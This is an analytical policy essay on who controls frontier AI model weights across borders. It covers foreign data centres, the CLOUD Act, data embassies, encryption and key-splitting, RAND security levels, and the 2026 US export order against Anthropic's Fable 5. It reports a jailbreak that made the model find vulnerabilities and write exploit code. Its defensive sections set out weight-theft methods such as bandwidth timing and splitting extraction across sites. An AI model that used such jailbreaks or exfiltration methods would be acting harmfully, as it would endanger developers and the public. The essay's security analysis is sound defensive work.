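Suppose the US government orders a model offline, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a Gulf ministry that depends on the model orders the operator to keep it running. The operator has to disobey one of them. If its American staff delete the local copy remotely before officials there can react, the Gulf state can fine the subsidiary or arrest its employees, but it will not get the model back. If the officials disconnect the site from the outside network first, the copy may keep running locally. The US government could then punish the American companies and stop new chips from reaching the owner, but neither measure would shut down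 the machines running the copy.

Suppose the Gulf state's security service orders the subsidiary's engineers to make it a copy of the weights, and the US government forbids the operator to allow it. The operator's headquarters will probably obey the US government, because most of the operator's property and customers are in the United States. But the engineers are in the Gulf and could go to prison for refusing the order. A developer worried that they would comply should make sure nobody on site can copy the weights.

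The Gulf state's order would not automatically excuse the operator in an American court. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against sending evidence abroad did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. Judges weigh the interests of both countries, and they may be more lenient with a company that tried in good faith to comply. A Gulf court would presumably put its own government's order first.

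Companies from other countries face similar conflicts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites *King v. OVH*, in which a provider faced a Canadian production order even though its headquarters and the data were both in the EU.

### The emails in Dublin

The best-known American dispute of this kind began in December 2013, when a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant could not authorise a search in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

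A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because nothing in the 1986 statute showed that Congress meant warrants issued under it to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question a month later by passing the CLOUD Act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The government still needs a warrant or another suitable legal order. A provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force, but no Gulf state does, so the operator in the invented case would have to rely on the court's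 general willingness to respect foreign law.

A warrant might reach a developer's weights on a cloud operator's servers, because they too are data that a provider stores for a customer. But the Act was written for criminal investigations, in which prosecutors want to read data, as they did with the emails in Dublin. With weights, a government is more likely to want to stop someone from using or copying them, and the Act gives it no power to order a provider to delete data, switch off a model or bring a file back to the country. To do that, it would need something like the export powers it used in June 2026.

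The American government also has less need for a foreign copy. Microsoft kept the contents of the emails only in Dublin, but the copy of the weights in the Gulf is one of many. If officials in Washington want to examine the model, they can ask the developer for the copy in Texas.

Disclosing weights is riskier than disclosing emails, however, because an official who receives the weights can run the whole model and pass it on. Other governments can adopt the CLOUD Act's principle. If employees in an American operator's Paris office could download weights from Texas, a French court with similar powers could order them to do so. A rule that kept every copy in the United States would not prevent this unless it also restricted who could download the weights from abroad.

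### How often is the operator American?

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much computing power outside the United States a government could reach through the companies that run it. They collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question for each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

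The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They labelled well-known providers such as AWS, Microsoft and Huawei as operators by default, then checked each case and removed companies that had only supplied money or hardware. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, their share of the value was 56 per cent. Across all projects, Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value, and companies from the host country operated 11 per cent.

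The largest gap in the data is the 36 per cent of value with no identified operator. The American share would remain 48 per cent if none of those operators were American, but would rise to 84 per cent if all of them were. Where the researchers knew the operator, the American share was about 75 per cent. The sample may also be skewed, because the standard question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and China publishes little about its data centres. Value is an imperfect measure of computing power, since construction costs vary between countries.

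Richardson and colleagues combined their figure with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent gives 76 per cent, the share of world capacity over which the US government may have a legal claim. The title of Synergy's report suggests that it counted only hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by big technology companies, so the two figures probably cover different sets of data centres.

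The study's definition of an operator is also too broad to show who could act on the weights. Its default list includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers with their own servers. A government could order Equinix to cut the power, but Equinix usually couldn't log in to a customer's machine and delete a file. AWS has much more control over the machines it rents out. The 48 per cent is therefore better as a rough measure of where Washington could make a legal claim than of how many models it could switch off.

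Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), divide the question into three levels: how much AI computing power is in a country's territory, the nationality of the companies behind the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They surveyed nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

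A country can host AI data centres but depend on foreign companies to run them or supply their chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a survey that found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) with AI chips in 33 countries. The United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had such regions run by a domestic provider. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the American share of accelerators above 95 per cent and names China as the only other country with domestic suppliers.

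In the Gulf case, the territory is local and the chips are American, but the middle level depends on the wording. In their summary, Hawkins and colleagues define it by who owns the data centres, which would make it local. In a passage that ITPro quotes from the study, they define it by who operates them, which would make it American. For weights, the operator's nationality is probably more useful than the owner's, because the operator's staff can work on the machines from abroad. The three levels also leave out the developer and the engineers, who may decide what happens to a particular copy. That is reasonable in a study of a country's access to computing power, but anyone writing a rule about weights would have to consider them.

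### Could a data embassy hold the weights?

Two governments can avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance whose law applies. Estonia did so to protect its public records from an attack on the country. Under the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, signed in June 2017, Luxembourg hosts a data centre, known as a data embassy, for the Estonian state. The agreement's preamble calls the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations "not sufficient" for this purpose. The convention protects an embassy's premises and archives but does not mention servers in a separate building.

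An ordinary backup abroad is subject to the host country's courts and warrants, as an analyst at the research firm Gartner explains in ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. But a data embassy's servers have immunity like a physical embassy's. Ministries encrypt their backups before sending them to Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, and the decryption keys stay in Estonia. Nobody can alter or delete the stored backups, and each ministry must practise restoring its data every year. The data embassy began with ten critical datasets, and Estonia added a live government cloud in 2026.

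Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, who uses Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg to argue that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory. The same arrangement would work for a backup of model weights. The United States and Luxembourg could agree that an encrypted copy was immune from Luxembourg's courts, and anyone who seized the file would be unable to use it without the key. The two countries would have to drop Estonia's rule against deletion, since the American government might want to destroy the copy.

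A copy that serves users is harder to protect because the machines normally have to decrypt the weights to run them, so the home state relies much more on the host's promise to stay out. Ownership also makes immunity harder to arrange. Estonia's records belong to the state that signed the agreement, but frontier weights usually belong to a company, which cannot grant itself immunity. Its government would have to negotiate on its behalf, and the host would have to extend the protection to a private business.

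A Saudi draft law of April 2025 shows how a host country might let foreign law apply within its borders. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia Introduces a Draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub itself. In an extended hub, authorised companies would operate under the foreign country's law, for their own use or to serve others. A local provider would run a virtual hub, but the content held there would be subject to foreign jurisdiction. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an extended hub would need an agreement between the two governments. The firm also says that the content foreign law could govern in a virtual hub includes software and data. That category seems broad enough to cover model weights.

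The draft was still not law in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). G42 was then offering governments a similar service in Abu Dhabi. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework for such arrangements and presents them as a way for countries to use AI infrastructure abroad.

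If the Gulf state in the invented case had made the data centre an extended hub under American law, it could not lawfully order the engineers to copy the weights or keep the model running against Washington's wishes. But it would give up much of its power over a system that its ministries and citizens might depend on, and that someone could use to launch cyberattacks from its territory. It would probably want an exception for emergencies, and a government that wants to seize a model can easily declare an emergency. The agreement would bind only the two governments, so India, for example, could still make demands of its citizen.

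In Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in India calls data embassies a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". She points to the drone strikes that hit AWS data centres in the Gulf region in March 2026, which shut the stock market and disrupted airports. Legal immunity would not have prevented those strikes. Losing a copy of the weights in a similar strike would matter less than losing a country's only copy of its land register, because the developer will have other copies. Seizure is the greater danger for weights, and the host state is the government best placed to seize them, even though it has promised to prevent seizure.

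## Who has custody of a file that can be copied, encrypted and split?

A government that seizes a data centre gets the machines, but not necessarily a usable model. If the drives contain an encrypted copy and the key is in another country, its officers have several terabytes of data they cannot read. If the model is running when they arrive, the decrypted weights are probably in the machines' memory, and a skilled team may be able to extract them. Custody of weights consists of several powers, such as possessing the drives and controlling the key, and different parties can hold them.

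### Six powers over one copy

One party can hold the drives and machines that store an encrypted weights file while another holds the keys to decrypt it. Running the model requires both the storage and the keys, at least while it loads. Custody also includes the power to copy, move and delete the file. These powers overlap, because moving a file over a network means copying it and then deleting the original. A government that orders a developer to move its weights home therefore has to trust that somebody deleted the foreign copy.

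The table shows a typical division of these powers when nothing special protects the weights while the model runs.

| Power | Developer's own site | Rented cloud | Foreign partner's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the storage | Developer | Cloud operator | Partner |
| Hold the keys | Developer | Developer, operator or both | Partner |
| Run the model | Developer | Developer, or the operator if it sells the model as a service | Partner |
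| Copy the weights | Developer's authorised staff | Developer, and any operator staff who can read the decrypted weights | Partner's staff |
| Move them | Developer | Developer or operator | Partner |
| Delete them | Developer | Developer or operator | Partner, or the developer if the partner allows remote access |

Keeping the encryption keys gives a developer only limited protection if it rents the machines that run its model. The machines have to decrypt the weights to run them, and an operator with full control of a machine can usually read its memory. In an interview with the business news service EnterpriseAM, Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory calls this the "panopticon effect", meaning that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

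A foreign partner may promise to use its powers responsibly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, listed G42 of Abu Dhabi among twelve AI developers with published safety policies. An American developer can learn the partner's intentions from such a policy, but the partner could still copy the weights.

### Counting copies and splitting keys

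The simplest safeguard is an inventory of every copy, with its location and the people who can read it. RAND advises developers either to prevent staff from making unlisted copies or to search the network for them regularly. For protection against insiders and organised criminals, it recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers cannot make another copy. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy. But an inventory lists only the copies the developer knows about, so it cannot show that nobody else has one.

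A developer can also require two people to approve any operation that exposes the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing this with cryptography, so that neither person can act alone even by tampering with the approval software. One simple method is to split the key K into two shares. The developer picks a random string of bits, K₁, as long as the key, and calculates the other share:

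K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either share alone is random noise, but combining the two with ⊕ gives back K. Other schemes make five shares, any three of which recover the key. Unlike a share of the key, a single shard of a model's weights contains some of what training produced.

If the home government held a share, a copy abroad could not start without its agreement. Once the model was running, though, withholding the share would have no effect until the machines next restarted. Two-person approval also fails if the two people conspire or a hacker takes over both accounts. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore require at least one of the two to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

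### How fast can the weights leave?

Large files take time to send, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the building. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter contains 16 trillion bits. Dividing this by the connection speed gives the time needed to send the model, ignoring overheads.

| Outgoing limit | Full model, 2 terabytes | 4-bit version, 0.5 terabytes |
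|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

If transfers are limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief needs over two weeks to take the full model, but under five days if they can compress it first. The limit gives the security team that long to notice the theft, so it is useful only if someone is monitoring transfers.

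The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right for different sites. A research site could manage with 10 megabits a second, which carries about 300,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for some 6,000 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. A site serving a million people at once would need about 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief with that capacity could take the full model in under three hours.

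The limits also have to account for other copies. Suppose a developer has identical copies at 100 sites and limits outgoing data from each to 10 megabits a second. A thief who has broken into all of them can take a different hundredth of the file from each and have the whole model in less than four and a half hours. The developer would have to monitor the total data leaving all its sites, and a government that could see only the sites in its own country would miss most of the theft.

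Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a drive in a bag, so a site also needs guards and searches. The limits work best when the software that reads the weights can do very little. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request. Someone who called it a million times a second could read out a trillion weights in under 12 days. RAND would let researchers use only narrow interfaces that the security team has checked for this kind of abuse.

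### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit. Confidential computing also protects them while they are in use. A chip that supports this has a secret identity key built into its hardware. When the chip starts up, it measures the software it has loaded and signs a report. The developer, who may be in another country, checks the report and sends the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is approved. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

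With this arrangement, a foreign partner could hold the storage and run the model without being able to copy the weights. Sending the partner the encrypted file might still legally be an export. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

It still had important gaps in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to isolate memory and check code, but point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor for this. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. That may be acceptable to a developer worried about a dishonest administrator working remotely, but it is much less reassuring against a host state, which could take the machine to a laboratory and spend months on it. Someone might also combine several approved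 operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

### Deleting a copy from far away

A developer can remotely delete a foreign copy only if the machine is switched on, connected and still under the developer's control. An operator or host state that wants to keep the model can disconnect the machine before the delete command arrives.

Destroying the decryption key avoids some of these problems. If every backup is encrypted with a key that exists only in Texas, the developer can make all of them useless without contacting any foreign machine. This works only if there is no spare key, which is why RAND's strictest benchmark rules out any alternative way to recover keys. But a developer who loses the key by accident also loses those copies, and destroying the key does not affect weights that a machine has already decrypted.

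For running copies, a developer could make each chip request permission every day and erase its key and the decrypted weights if it received no answer. Disconnecting a chip from the network would then stop the model rather than preserve the copy, unless someone had defeated the chip's protections. But a network failure in Texas could also shut down every foreign site, and a hospital or ministry that depended on the model would be unlikely to accept that risk. Even if all the listed machines erased their copies, nobody could prove that there were no copies on unlisted machines.

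### RAND's five levels, and where developers stand

RAND's 2024 study provides the usual standard for judging these protections. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop. For the study, researchers interviewed about thirty experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
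| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few storage sites; narrow interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

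The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND concluded nobody could achieve SL5 at the time.

Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 has to resist an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft.

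Outside estimates place most developers around the middle of the scale. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that developers do not state this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. It also describes an April 2026 incident in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor. Reaching a model is not the same as taking its weights, but a developer that loses track of a contractor's access to a model could also lose track of access to the weights.

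The developers' claims are broadly consistent with these estimates. Anthropic has said its current security standard protects against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another newsletter article, reports that Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its policy that its next standard would protect against states, and that Google DeepMind planned only as far as SL4. The author did not think Anthropic was on track.

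If these accounts are right, a determined state could probably steal weights from most developers wherever they kept them. Moving a copy from a foreign site to a domestic one would not solve that problem if both sites had SL3 security.

### Are weights safer at home?

The claim that weights are safer at home is strongest when the threat is seizure by a host state and weakest when it is hacking. The evidence for the claim is mostly expert judgement, such as the 2024 warnings by Mahmood and Pilz, and includes no count of thefts at home and abroad.

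**Remote intrusion** can succeed in any country. RAND's examples of severe breaches include those at American intelligence agencies, nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. A theft at home is easier to investigate, which may help the authorities catch the thief, but catching the thief will not recover the weights. Removing any copy, foreign or domestic, leaves hackers one fewer target.

The risk from insiders is a better argument for keeping weights at home, where domestic agencies can vet employees. But vetting did not stop Robert Hanssen from spying on the FBI from within, or Ana Montes from passing American secrets to Cuba for well over a decade. RAND adds that a foreign agency can hide its identity when recruiting an employee by pretending to represent a cause the employee already supports. It can also threaten relatives abroad. At a foreign site, the host government can use these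 methods too.

**Seizure by a host state** is outside most of RAND's analysis, which assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly. But RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. This is a strong reason not to keep a complete copy in such a country.

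The risk of **physical attack** depends on the developer's home country. A data centre in Texas is far from Iran's drones, so an American developer is safer keeping its only copy there than in the Gulf. A developer in Ukraine or Taiwan might reasonably want to keep a copy abroad.

### What the strikes of March 2026 destroyed

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged equipment there. AWS described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). It expected restoring power and connections to take at least a day. Several banks in the Emirates had outages at the same time, though it was unclear whether the damage to AWS had caused them.

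AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", so that customers who spread their work across them can survive the loss of one. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, told Fortune (2026) that losing a single data centre would generally matter fairly little to Amazon's operations. But in April the disruption reached a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage there exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026).

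Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS acknowledged the permanent loss of data held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. AWS was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates.

A developer with other copies of its model could still have lost a fine-tuned version or a late checkpoint stored only in Bahrain. If a rule kept every copy in one country, the developer would have to spread copies across distant sites there to guard against such a loss.

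A strike also makes custody uncertain, because the owner and operator may not know for some time which drives survived or who has them. If the weights on the drives are encrypted, the developer can make them unreadable by destroying the key. Otherwise, it may have to assume that whoever clears the rubble has a copy.

The operator's nationality may also make a data centre a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the American military, EnterpriseAM reports. Host countries can strengthen the buildings, and officials in the Emirates have hinted at putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM estimate the cost of fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, and of advanced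 security at up to 5 per cent of construction costs. A frontier data centre can afford these measures, but fences would not protect it from missiles.

### Weights compared with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that material which has left one place must be somewhere else. At regular intervals, the operator of a nuclear plant measures its stock and calculates how much is missing:

missing = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

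If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 82 left, 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Measurements are never exact, so small differences are normal, but a large one means someone has made a mistake or taken plutonium.

Suppose a developer applies the same sum to copies of a model. It starts with four, makes one more, deletes two and has three left. The sum balances, but a thief may have made a perfect copy last week, because copying weights, unlike stealing plutonium, does not reduce the stock. The developer could still use the sum to detect the disappearance of a listed copy, but not unauthorised copying, which is the theft that governments fear most.

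Border controls are also weaker for weights than for plutonium. Plutonium gives off radiation that detectors can pick up, while a portable drive holding a frontier model looks like any other. Governments mostly depend on developers to notice and report a theft. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would count the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

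Some nuclear inspection methods carry over to model weights. Inspectors can seal a room, put cameras at its exits and check that nobody has added a network connection. They can also count the chips, which, like plutonium, can't be copied the way a file can. Counting chips would therefore be more reliable than counting files for a treaty or a national inspectorate.

### Weights compared with secret documents

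Rules for classified information seem a better guide, because governments wrote them for things people can copy. They limit access to people who have passed background checks and need the information for their work, and they require the most sensitive material to be kept in specially built rooms. Thiergart and colleagues adapt American standards for these rooms to protect model weights. Their version would forbid windows except where safety codes require them, shield the rooms against radio signals and require two fully vetted people to be present at all times.

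In some ways weights are easier to protect than ordinary secrets, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers the way a spy can memorise an informant's name. A limit on outgoing data can therefore delay a theft of weights for weeks, though it would hardly slow the theft of a one-page document. Training methods are more like ordinary secrets because they can leak in a conversation.

The comparison is less helpful once a developer sells access to the model. Officials can lock a secret document in a safe until someone with clearance needs it, but a commercial model runs continuously for millions of people without clearance. American rules also generally classify a new document that repeats or paraphrases classified information. If that rule were applied literally to a model, every answer to a customer could be classified. Thiergart and colleagues treat a protected model's outputs as sensitive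 because a rival could train on them, but their standard is for models that a developer uses internally.

Private companies also lack some of the government's powers. The draft replaces official security clearances with the company's own checks, and its authors are unsure whether these would be good enough without government help. The government could not normally classify weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers. Executive Order 13526, which governs most American classification, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. To classify the company's weights, the government would need a contract with the developer or a new law.

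## Is using a model over the internet the same as exporting it?

Hosted access lets people exchange text with a model without receiving its weights. If the law treats that exchange as an export, a developer can violate export law even if every copy of the weights stays in the country, and a government can control who uses the model without regulating where copies are held. The US Commerce Department acted on this view for eighteen days in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

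### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

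The "is informed" letter arrived on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026), and the Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

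Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, because an internet address or a payment card can suggest where a customer is but not their citizenship. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans in the United States, whose use the letter did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

BIS normally uses such letters more narrowly. It has often sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). A letter to Nvidia in April 2025 restricted exports of one type of chip, the H20, to one country, China (National Law Review). The letter to Anthropic restricted a commercial service in every country, including US allies. Businesses and government users in those allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy (Woodward and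 Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The approved organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained restricted for a few more days. This is understandable, because Mythos had a short list of known users while Fable was open to anyone.

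Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic kept Mythos restricted to approved American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Lutnick cited several commitments by Anthropic, including to report security risks and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. Mondaq notes that Anthropic has since amended its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let it obey a similar order without shutting out everyone.

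### What the two sides said

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, later gave the government's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

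Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. It argued that recalling a model over a finding like this would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law with a clear and fair process.

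If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. The government's better argument is that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public, and Amazon had found a way around them within days. But this is a reason to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model from everybody, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one. Export law gave Commerce power over foreign users only. The complete shutdown did deal with the danger, but it happened because Anthropic had no way to check its customers' nationality.

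Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July, saying that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the evaluation. The improved safeguards block Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but they also wrongly block more ordinary programming requests than before.

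### Does an answer release the model?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before. The statute expressly allows Commerce to impose such a control by informing a company that it needs a licence, so Commerce could do this by letter. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covers these models, a court might consider the lack of one a serious defect, whether or not access counts as an export.

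The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Fable and Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk. But using the provision to require licences for every foreign person has no precedent. Commerce could reply that a user in Canada might pass dangerous answers on to Russia, though the same reasoning would justify worldwide licensing of almost anything.

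Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers of items that the regulations cover, so Commerce has to show that the model is such an item. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify anything for which Anthropic's models are required. Commerce would also be controlling a model itself for the first time, since the January 2025 rule controlled only weights.

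Commerce then has to show that giving someone access to the model counts as exporting it. Exporting an item ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country. When a customer in Toronto uses a copy of Fable hosted in Texas, the model's answer is sent to Canada while the weights stay in Texas.

For a foreign customer inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. A visitor can watch a machine at work without learning how to build it, and Fable's users see even less,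 because the answers do not show them the weights, architecture or source code.

The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. People can hardly read object code, unlike the source code that programmers write. A company in California can give a foreign employee a program's object code without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work out some of the source code from it. Commerce might argue that customers can reproduce a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but Harvard Law Review questions why that possibility should count as a release when the possibility of recovering source code does not.

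This exclusion also raises the question of whether weights count as object code, since machines can use them but people can barely read them. If the law treated weights as software in object code form, a foreign employee in California could receive a complete copy without a deemed export. In January 2025, BIS avoided this problem by listing weights as technology instead of software. It has since removed that entry, so the classification of weights is less certain, though Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review regard them as technology.

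Commerce's own advice on cloud computing is its hardest obstacle. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software or computing power remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. It reasoned that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and the cloud industry had relied on them for years. An agency can change its position, but a court will usually expect it to give reasons.

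Anthropic might have had a further defence, because the regulations exempt software and technology that is already published. Commerce could treat using Fable as a release only if use reveals the model, but in that case Anthropic revealed it to the general public on 9 June, and the exemption might apply. The defence could still fail, since published material must be free for the public to pass on, and it would not help with Mythos, which was never open to the public.

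### The best case for the government

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive. She argues that export controls have long covered intangible things, and that a model with military uses is exactly what they are for. If officials think foreigners can unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a good argument for acting quickly, because nobody can recall a model's answer once a hostile government has it. But urgency does not widen what the statute covers, so officials may still lack the legal power to stop access.

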